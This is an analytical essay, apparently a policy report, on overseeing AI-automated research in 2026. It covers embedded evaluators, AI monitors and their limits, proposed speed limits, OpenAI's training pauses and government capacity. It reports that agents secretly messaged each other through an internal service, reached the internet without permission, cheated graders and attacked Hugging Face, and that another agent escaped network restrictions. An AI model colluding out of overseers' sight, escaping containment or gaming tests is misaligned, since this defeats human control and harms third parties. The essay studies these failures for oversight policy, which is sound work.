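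Anthropic said the redacted information could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is a good one, because publishing the best methods for automating research would work against pacing. But a company protecting commercial secrets would give the same reason, and readers can't tell how much of the hidden material would have helped a rival. As a compromise, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies share sensitive measurements only with auditors or key government officials. A second evaluator could then check METR's reasoning even if the public could not.

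An evaluator also sees only what the company agrees to show. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached any conclusion. Anthropic had publicly proposed three measurements, and the one it considered most verifiable was of this split. METR also did not ask for or receive the chance to try the unreleased models, so its findings about them come from records and interviews.

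Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill may hesitate to criticise it. METR disclosed that its willingness to object to redactions could affect its future access. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but disclosure can't remove the incentive to hold back criticism. Amodei's model for embedded evaluators is bank supervisors, who work inside banks and keep most of what they learn confidential. But the law gives supervisors their access, so a bank can't cancel an examination that is going badly.

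Working inside Anthropic clearly helped METR report faster. It published its findings a week after the work ended, whereas its outside review of the February risk report took 73 days. Even so, its judgement about the models that Anthropic had on 15 July appeared 113 days later. Permanent on-site evaluators could shorten that delay, and Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with some. But METR's work inside the company involved two and a half people for eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work, and they studied how fast the research was going, which is a much smaller job than checking it.

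### Whether AI can do the checking

A company can add reviewers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on Amodei's second essay, reports that Anthropic is moving over 100 more technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, including some of its most senior capabilities specialists. Moves like this help, but no company can keep expanding its pool of experienced reviewers as fast as agents increase their output. The obvious alternative is to have AI do some of the oversight.

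Anthropic tried using AI to do alignment research in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten failures in small open models. Researchers could already measure these failures, which included deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

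That is an impressive result on the kind of problem that suits agents best. Each failure came with a score, so an agent could try a method, see whether the score improved and try again. People had already noticed each failure and decided how to measure it. The experiment doesn't show whether agents could find a failure that nobody had described, or whether methods that work on small models would work on the frontier models that do the research.

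Much of research is choosing what to try when there is no score to go by. Baig, Joren and Benton tested how well models do this in *TASTE* (2026), in which a model reads two proposals for safety research and picks the better one. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. In a November rerun, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it (Sarah Wang, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*).

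With only 92 pairs in the test, a model that guessed would get 46 right on average, and often as few as 41 or as many as 51. The best model's 60% is about 55 right, only just outside the range that luck would usually produce. The rerun is therefore evidence that a large improvement in general ability did not bring a large improvement on this task, but it isn't good evidence that newer models have worse judgement.

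A company could have many AI judges vote. If each were right 60% of the time and their mistakes were independent, a majority vote of 13 would be right 77% of the time, the same as the human estimate. But 13 copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes, so their vote might be hardly better than a single judge. The company could run more copies with more computing power, but that wouldn't easily give it judges that make different mistakes.

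Other evidence is a little more favourable. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* cites a claim that models now pick the better next step in a research project about 64% of the time, up from 51% the previous November. An interviewee who had used Mythos said it had better research taste than any earlier model but was "not as good as your average researcher", perhaps meaning the average at Anthropic. Choosing a next step may be easier than comparing whole proposals, since a researcher can often find out within days whether the step worked.

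An overseer may also be weaker than the system it oversees. METR has studied this by giving an agent a software task and a different, hidden task, and having another model, the monitor, review the agent's actions and flag the hidden task. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how the relative strength of the two models affected the monitor's accuracy. A company could use results like these to choose the least expensive monitor that is accurate enough.

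*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) treats oversight as a contest between an overseer and the model it oversees, and rates both with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. A chess player with a 400-point lead should score about ten times as much as the opponent. The paper estimates that when the overseen model has a 400-point lead in general ability, oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in a debate game, but only 10% of the time when the overseer has to find a backdoor hidden in code. The debate figure is encouraging because a second strong model points out the first one's errors, but reviewing AI research is closer to finding hidden flaws in code.

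Critics object that using AI models to supervise AI research is circular. If people can't trust a model to do research unsupervised, they have no obvious reason to trust it, or a closely related one, to supervise. Two copies of a model might share a flaw, and a deceptive model might approve another's sabotage.

One option is to have an older model, which people have studied for longer, check the newer model's work. The older model is less likely to be scheming, but it is also less capable, which makes checking harder. A company could reduce this difference in ability by using a chain of models, each checking one slightly stronger than itself, but each added check could also fail. If each check independently had a 95% chance of working, all the checks in a chain of ten would work only about 60% of the time.

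Another reply is that checking can be much easier than doing. If a computer can verify a mathematical proof, nobody needs to trust its author. Chan and colleagues compare AI assistance to higher-level programming languages, which let people write complex software without reading machine code. Programmers trust the compiler that translates their code, even though its rare bugs can be subtle. But a compiler has an exact specification, and it doesn't choose what the program is for. The comparison therefore works well for AI that carries out a precisely described experiment, but badly for AI that decides which experiments to run.

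People can also test a checker without trusting it, by planting errors and sabotage in real research and counting how many it finds. This seems to be the best answer to the circularity objection, because trust in the checker comes from a measurement that people made. As with monitors, though, the test covers only the errors people think to plant. Human review is likely to remain scarce longest for judging which research is worthwhile, because even experts' labels are uncertain there.

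### Amodei's speed limit and the rest of his five principles

In his November essay, Amodei proposed legislation to slow the loop itself while people work on these problems. His outline has five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes them at length.

| Principle | What the law would require |
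|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with a government power to block releases, internal use and training |
| Embedded evaluators | Roughly employee-like access to safety practices and risk controls |
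| Speed limits on recursive self-improvement | For example, a wait before a significantly more capable model may help to improve its successors |
| Pacing the frontier | No training or deployment of more capable models without matching gains in safety and security |

Under existing policies, companies mostly test models before releasing them to customers. Amodei's first two principles would cover models that only a company's own staff use, which is where automated research happens. The third would give evaluators a legal right to the access that Anthropic can currently withdraw.

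The speed limit on recursive self-improvement is the most direct response to a shortage of review. Amodei considers full recursive self-improvement, with no people involved, dangerous. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026), the legal wait would last 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted voluntarily. During Anthropic's wait, researchers may still use the new model for safety and security work.

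A wait of 14 days would delay the next model by much less than 14 days, because research continues with the old model. Let *W* be the length of the wait, and let *r* be how many times faster research goes with the new model than with the old one. In *W* days, the old model's help produces what the new model's help would have produced in *W*/*r* days, so

delay = W × (1 − 1/r)

| Wait | Delay if the new model makes research 1.3 times as fast | Delay if it makes research twice as fast |
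|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3 days | 7 days |
| 60 days | 14 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 21 days | 45 days |

At these illustrative speeds, the rule delays development only a little when models improve gradually, and more when a new model is a big advance, which is when people most need time to study it. It is worthwhile for a company to lose three days if its safety researchers get two weeks with a new model. At the same speeds, the voluntary wait hardly slows development, and even the legal one would mostly give people time for study.

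A law setting this rule would have to define which models are "significantly" more capable and when training ends. Companies save snapshots during training and could use a nearly finished model for research before the wait began. The exemption for safety work could also become a loophole, since a method that makes models cheat less may also make them better at their tasks. An evaluator could address some of these problems by reading a sample of the new model's tasks and asking what each was for.

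Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for automated research, and several could help inspectors check compliance. Lists of each AI system's permissions would show whether the new model could reach the research systems during the wait, and records of how a company distributes its compute would show whether the model ran there. Both are fairly objective, and companies could collect them easily. If an inspector found that a new model had used a large amount of compute on pretraining experiments in its first week, that would be good evidence of a breach.

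It is harder to measure whether people remain meaningfully involved. Inspectors could track how researchers spend their time and how often AI makes high-stakes decisions. But a company could satisfy a rule about human involvement by having someone approve every decision without reading it. That would lower its figure for AI-led research without improving its review. A better measure, from Chan and colleagues, is to count the errors in finished work that review missed, though they rate this as the most demanding of their oversight metrics. Evaluators could make it less demanding by planting some of the errors themselves.

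The fifth principle would be the hardest to enforce as a limit on the rate of progress. Suppose a law allowed companies to improve their models no more than 1.5 times as fast as they did before late 2025. Even with eleven weeks of unusually good access to Anthropic, METR produced estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how it analysed the scores. Anthropic could have cited the low estimate as evidence that it had complied, while a regulator cited the high one to dispute this. A waiting period avoids that dispute because an inspector only has to check when a model finished training and what it did next.

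## The training pauses of 2026 and the pressure of competition

The waiting period in Amodei's outline would delay a company by days or weeks. OpenAI had already given up a similar amount of time by October 2026, having twice paused some of its training after agents got past its controls. These pauses are the best evidence so far of how a frontier company responds when its oversight fails and what its rivals do in the meantime.

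### The attack on Hugging Face

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began training several research models that it did not plan to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that many of the agents were supposed to work alone but found a way to leave notes for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages. The earliest note dates from 12 May. Two weeks later, an agent reached the internet without permission.

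An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but when the service broke down in early July, the leaders who handled the outage did not know that agents had been using it as a message board. Staff closed some security holes and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the notes. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations. By 8 July, agents had built a new message board and were back on the internet.

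The agents' task was a set of 898 hacking problems, which OpenAI ran with reduced safeguards to find out what the models could do. The set included 198 problems that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the board. Agents that got stuck began looking for answers on other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's. Most of them had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. The grader did not check this, so the rest of the attack gained them nothing.

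METR's investigation found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A few refused to take part. Hugging Face disclosed the activity on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, 68 days after the first note, and the company began stopping the evaluations that day.

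OpenAI had tools that might have shortened those 68 days. It was already monitoring many of its training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but it had not turned the monitors on for these evaluations. OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved the monitor's ability to spot this kind of behaviour during its investigation. The evaluations also ran without the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT, which in a later test could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

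In Chan and colleagues' terms, OpenAI achieved far less oversight than it had the capacity for. Poor communication made this worse, since people who had seen a warning sign did not tell those who could act on it. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, argues that competition can strip oversight bodies of the power to escalate concerns even though they still exist on paper. The missed warning in May fits that description, but OpenAI's account does not blame competition, and large companies also miss warnings for more ordinary reasons.

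### The August pause

OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored code execution in a more restricted form, then reviewed each type of work to decide whether it could resume.

On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached "Critical" capability in cybersecurity. Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of such a model, whether or not the company plans to release it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI could be the first frontier developer to commit to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

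On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and a significant amount of work on Astra had to wait until engineers moved it to more secure systems. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, as did the Astra work that already met the new standard. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new systems first, so the pause most affected work that would have made models more capable.

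Before each type of work could resume, it needed stronger isolation from the internet and other internal systems. Monitoring also became compulsory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. Detectors now inspect the model's internal activity at every token and refer suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more compute and read the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system finding something. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

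Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) objected that a model's chain of thought does not always accurately describe its motives. Pachocki replied that OpenAI knew of this risk and had designed its training to minimise it. His reply addresses only part of the problem, since OpenAI later found that Astra's reasoning was less informative than Sol's. But the new system also monitors the model's actions and internal activity, so it does not depend entirely on what the model writes.

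A shortage of oversight partly caused this pause, but the problem was that OpenAI had not run its monitors everywhere, not that they were unable to interpret the agents. A company can fix incomplete coverage in weeks with engineers and computing power. It can't do the same for covert sandbagging, because OpenAI has no reliable method for it. The August pause is therefore little evidence of how long development would stop if a company decided to wait for a new monitoring technique.

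OpenAI was also acting under a rule, though a loose one. The framework required adequate safeguards, but OpenAI itself judged what was adequate, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework at the same time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold, and OpenAI released it that month.

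### The September pause

On 20 September, OpenAI was training an agent to search for information using a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. The agent found a gap in the network restrictions and used it to reach a public chatbot. The Chinese newspaper report *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026) adds that the training already penalised such escapes.

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitor, which was on this time, raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The system should then have shut the run down automatically, but it did not, and the agent continued for about two and a half hours until somebody stopped it manually.

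In a passage quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI explained that its safety case for this run assumed that the model would be unable to reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch it if it did. The first assumption was false and the second was true. Neither covered what would happen after the alert, when the most time was lost. A safety case doesn't make its assumptions true, but it is useful here because it records what the company was relying on, so people can tell after an incident which part was wrong.

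OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. It announced this on 25 September, the same day it disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. ChatGPT and the service that sells OpenAI's models to other companies kept running. The published conditions for resuming were that OpenAI confirm the gap was closed and run more attack tests on the system. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

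The pause lasted until 1 October, according to the dates in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The public learned of its end on 23 October, when Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the company had tightened security and barred internet access.

*Securing our frontier model training environment* describes OpenAI's new arrangements. OpenAI now trains frontier models offline, behind several layers of isolation, and uses its strongest models to attack those layers and look for weaknesses. These included ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways for isolated tasks to communicate. The same kinds of failure had caused both incidents, so a quick repair of the one known gap would have left others open. OpenAI now runs the attack tests continually, which makes sense because each new model may find something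 that the last one missed.

Safety cases also became a broader requirement. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it can't yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI also required one review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before release.

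In response to the failed shutdown, OpenAI introduced Control Room on 9 November, a system for tracking AI work and stopping it faster. Training jobs now stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and a halt order stops a research job's output within 35 seconds, according to the Japanese report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

In September, nearly 170 minutes passed between the escape and the stop. If the alert had still taken 15 minutes but had immediately triggered the new 35-second halt, the total would have been under 16 minutes. Almost all of that time is detection, so a faster halt would hardly help. If people have to decide, the August rules allow them half an hour. The halt also depends on a monitor to trigger it, so its speed doesn't help when an agent goes unnoticed for 68 days.

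### How much time OpenAI lost

The two weeks in August and the 11 days in September and October add up to 25 days, or 6.8% of a year. OpenAI has not published the schedule it would otherwise have kept, so any estimate of the time lost depends on assumptions.

| Assumption | Days lost | Share of a year |
|---|---|---|
| Half the work needed for the next model stopped during the pauses | 12.5 | 3.4% |
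| All of it stopped | 25 | 6.8% |
| The largest training run set the schedule, and its hold began on 21 July | At least 47 | At least 13% |

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July. It has not said when the hold on its largest run began or ended, only that the hold was still in force on 26 August, 36 days after the disclosure. The third row is the sum of those 36 days and the 11 days of the September pause. OpenAI also abandoned the run from which the agent escaped and planned a new one, so it lost any time it had spent on that run. However, researchers who can't train a model can still analyse old results and plan new experiments, which may let them work faster afterwards.

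The release dates show no obvious gap. OpenAI was already running GPT-5.6 Sol in July and released Astra in September. *Safety*, OpenAI's list of announcements, dates the release of GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, to 5 November. GPT-6.2 Astra was available by 18 November, three months after OpenAI announced the August pause.

The pauses may have had an effect that is not visible in release dates. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI planned to delay Astra's release, but neither the official nor the company gave the original date, so outsiders cannot tell how late it was. The September pause interrupted models that may not reach customers for months. Release dates also depend on safeguards, marketing and the readiness of data centres, and a company can hide a delay by releasing a smaller update in the gap.

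Even the larger estimates are small compared with the recent acceleration. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. A company that doubled its pace and then lost 25 days would still make 1.86 times as much progress in the year as it used to. On Epoch's capability index, where frontier scores rise by 16.6 points a year, 25 days correspond to about one point. An outsider looking at benchmark scores would probably not notice the pause.

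The pauses show that an oversight failure can lead a company to stop frontier training that it wants to continue, at least for days or weeks. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". But managers still had to choose to stop, and much of the missing protection was isolation from the internet, which is more a matter of security than of oversight.

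### Whether a lone pause slows the field

OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Constantin that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but it gave no figure. Since ChatGPT stayed available, OpenAI probably lost less in sales than in research time and in engineers moved to security work. OpenAI also pays for the extra monitoring, having told The Next Web that it would not bill customers for the computing power.

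OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models after it paused training. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. It was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, so the first came out at about the time OpenAI resumed training. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Both companies must have done most of this work before the pause, and would probably have released the models anyway. OpenAI did not fall far behind. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Neon behind Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), which puts OpenAI among the leaders seven weeks after its pause ended.

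A simple model helps to separate the effect on one company from the effect on the field. Suppose a company is *L* days ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for *P* days, while the rival carries on at the same speed. The best model in the world then arrives late by

delay to the frontier = the smaller of *P* and *L*

If OpenAI had been ten days ahead of its rival, a 25-day pause would have delayed the frontier by ten days, after which the rival would have taken the lead. If OpenAI had not been ahead, the pause would not have delayed the frontier at all. Leads in 2026 were short and changed hands often, so most of the pause probably delayed OpenAI without slowing the field.

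The model leaves out ways that companies influence one another. A rival might hurry to exploit a pause, relax because it has less to fear, or take the pause as a warning. In August there was little sign of rivals taking it as a warning. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's argument that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause.

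北京商报 reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs in July and August and found three incidents in which its models had got out of a test environment because the network was misconfigured. By 12 September, Amodei had written that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. The same newspaper says that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, froze some reinforcement learning environments and paused non-essential training. Anthropic later delayed its next pretraining run by six weeks. If these reports are right, another company's trouble did slow Anthropic, but the incident seems to have influenced Anthropic more than that company's pause did.

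In a joint pause by the leading American companies, *L* would instead be the whole group's lead over everyone else. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese and some months behind the frontier. If the lag is six months, a joint pause of 25 days would delay the frontier by the full 25 days and use up about a seventh of the lead. If the group paused for the extra "year or two" that Amodei would like for alignment research, developers who had not joined would have the most capable models after six months.

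Those developers also keep approaching the level of ability at which OpenAI's agents became dangerous. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. A pause by the leading developers can't postpone that, but it can give them more time to work out defences first.

During the September pause, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay there, Condon reported. If the lead is that large, that is a reason to think the United States could pause briefly and stay ahead. The argument against pausing is stronger if the lead is small, but then the country has less of a lead to protect.

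### Antitrust law and a joint slowdown

American antitrust law is an obstacle to companies acting together. It lets each company decide for itself how much to produce and when, but it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less. Amodei conceded in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Six days after he published it, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for an AI slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). TechSpot links the suit to Altman's endorsement of Amodei's call.

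One answer to the subscribers is that people can say similar things in public without agreeing to do anything. OpenAI's conduct fits that answer quite well, since its August pause came before Amodei's essay and its September pause followed an escape from its own systems. The subscribers' best evidence is probably that several chief executives endorsed the same proposal within hours on the afternoon of 12 September. But an endorsement without dates or quantities commits a company to little, and at that point none of the companies had committed to a common schedule.

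Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies hold safety talks. Altman said safety work didn't have to wait for one. They can both be right, because they seem to have had different activities in mind. A company doesn't need permission to pause its own training, publish an incident report or admit evaluators. Agreeing with competitors on when to start the next training run or how capable a model may be is much riskier legally. The shared limits that Altman and Brockman proposed in November are agreements of this riskier kind, so OpenAI may need legal protection more than Altman suggested in September.

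OpenAI had moved in that direction by October. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for pacing through collective action among developers, combined with government measures that change incentives and make coordination easier. On 23 September, three days after the escape and before OpenAI announced the pause, Altman had told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable and called for global standards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).

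Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Guidance would tell companies which conversations the government considers safe, and regulators could easily withdraw it if companies abused it. But it would not stop private customers from suing, and private customers brought the September suit. A law requiring every frontier company to wait would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would not have to agree with one another.

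### Who should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) objects to the arrangement even if it is legal. He accepts that Amodei is probably sincere and that competition makes AI more dangerous, but writes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public." He also argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way.

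Karpf is particularly doubtful about embedded evaluators. He says bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an evaluator with the same skills earning $80,000 would eventually apply for a job there, while one paid a comparable salary by the company's funders would depend on those funders. He compares embedded evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

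Events since then support part of this. Anthropic decided which of METR's findings the public could read, and a member of METR's team had discussed a job at Anthropic. But METR published a figure that made Anthropic's public statement look less reassuring, which a captured auditor would have had a strong reason to leave out.

Amodei partly answers this in his essay. He commits Anthropic to evaluators immediately but also calls on governments to require them of other frontier companies, so it isn't fair to say he simply trusts the industry to regulate itself. The law he outlined in November would go further by giving evaluators legal access, though it would not by itself settle the question of pay. Government bank examiners also earn less than many of the people they examine, but the arrangement remains useful because their agency can punish the bank.

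Karpf would rather have regulators enforce the law more strictly and hold companies liable for the harm their products cause, an approach he takes from Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission. Liability would give companies a reason to be careful without letting them write the rules. But it works poorly for near misses. The attack on Hugging Face did little economic damage, so a court could have awarded little for it, whereas Amodei was worried about what a more capable swarm might do next time.

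OpenAI's pauses are better evidence for Karpf's main point than anything in Amodei's essay. OpenAI decided when to stop, which work was too risky and what would count as a repair. The published conditions for ending the September pause did not require anyone outside the company to agree, and OpenAI announced that training had resumed three weeks after it restarted. After the July attack, two independent research organisations published their own technical reports on the same day as OpenAI (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). But they were examining an attack that was already over, and OpenAI still decided when to resume training, while losing ground to its competitors every day it waited.

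## How fast and how well governments can respond

OpenAI decided for itself when its training was safe enough to restart. To make that decision, a government would need the legal power to stop a company, access to the model, technical staff who can judge it, and money for salaries and computing. It would also have to act on a warning soon enough for its order to matter. Strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. For example, an agency without legal power can only give advice, however many testers it hires.

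### What the main agencies have to work with

Britain's AI Security Institute has skilled people but little power. It lists more than 100 technical staff, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. However, it relies on companies' permission to test their models. When it found Claude Mythos 5 attacking real organisations during a July test, it could publish the finding but not take the model off the market.

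The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office demand documents, restrict or recall a model and impose fines, but Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that the office has enough people to use those powers. In late 2025 it had 125 staff, short of its goal of 140, including lawyers, economists and a unit called "AI for Societal Good". The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone.

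Pay is part of the reason. Senior technical roles at the AI Office pay $52,000–109,000, while comparable roles at the British institute start at $126,000. METR pays research engineers $200,000–340,000, and AI companies' European offices often pay senior experts more than that. Gardhouse and colleagues add that hiring is slow and that nobody has explained how the AI Office will get the computing power to test frontier models.

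The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, is weak in both the speed and the quality of its response. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence because President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power over companies | None of its own | None of its own | Fines, restrictions and recalls |
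| Access to models | By agreement | By agreement | By legal right |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | A small team | 125 in all roles (late 2025) |
| Money | About $80 million a year | $10 million a year | Part of the Commission's budget |

The British figure follows from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which puts the US centre's allocation at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the British institute. At the midpoint of METR's salary range, $10 million would pay about 37 people and leave nothing for computing.

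A bill in Congress would authorise $20 million a year for the US centre from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say how much the centre needs (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Legislators haven't settled the centre's duties, which makes its budget hard to set. Obernolte also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on hiring technical experts.

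The centre has also lacked steady leadership. The government hired and fired one director within days in April. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, became acting director (Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026)). In October the administration planned to have three senior officials from the centre report to the White House, which attributed the change to coordination problems with the Commerce Department (Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026)).

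That move might get a warning to the president sooner, but it could also make an unwelcome finding easier to bury, as critics told ABC News they feared. Outsiders already see less than they did, because the centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. In August members of Congress began asking why. On 24 November the centre released a draft for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The draft gives useful guidance on how to test for uplift, the extra help a model gives someone attempting a task, but it doesn't report how any particular model performed.

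### The US record in 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI in response to concern about Anthropic's Mythos model, which could expose weaknesses in the computer systems of banks, hospitals and governments. Under the order, security agencies maintain a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. A developer may ask whether a model under development crosses the test's threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency decides. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

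Every step is voluntary for the developer. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause saying the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to work out the details.

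The 30-day window was a political compromise between the original draft, which allowed up to 90 days, and companies, which wanted 14, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026). The Next Web describes the draft's review as mandatory and says Trump rejected it on 21 May because it "could dull America's edge on AI technology". Nobody seems to have based the window on how long a good test takes. METR needed 73 days to review a single Anthropic risk report. An agency also needs three times as many testers to do the same work in 30 days as in 90, and the order came without a larger budget for the US centre.

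The order is unlikely to slow development much. Companies can prepare a release while the government tests the model, so the 30 days need not add to the schedule. By the time testing starts, the model already exists, and staff may have used it for research for weeks. The classified test covers cyber capabilities but not sabotage or automated research.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. It proposes using research centres that already work for the Defense Department as assessors, since they don't depend on AI companies for money. This would add capacity fairly cheaply, because the centres already have secure buildings and technical staff. It wouldn't increase public scrutiny, though, and in early November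 The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, the laws on supplying sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic restored the models 19 days later, on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats this episode as part of a licensing system in practice.

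The government evidently had the power to pull a model and could do so quickly. It didn't need many testers, because an order like this takes lawyers more than engineers. Testers matter more for deciding when a model can safely return, and an agency that can't judge that has to guess or negotiate. The pace here was a political choice. The order affected customers more than research, since taking a product off the market doesn't stop a company from working on the next one.

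OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to the same Lawfare analysis. Lawyers writing for Mondaq had warned that the voluntary framework might be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stayed out risked harm to its reputation and attention from national security officials. A company also has good reason to agree to such a request if it knows the government can impose export controls.

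Governments can use informal pressure where the law has a gap, but it is a poor substitute for licensing. A licensing law would normally state what an applicant has to show, how long the agency may take and where to appeal. Without such rules, a company can't prepare for a review, and outsiders can't tell whether a model was delayed because it was dangerous or because its maker was out of favour with the government. They also can't tell whether a model was released on time because it was safe.

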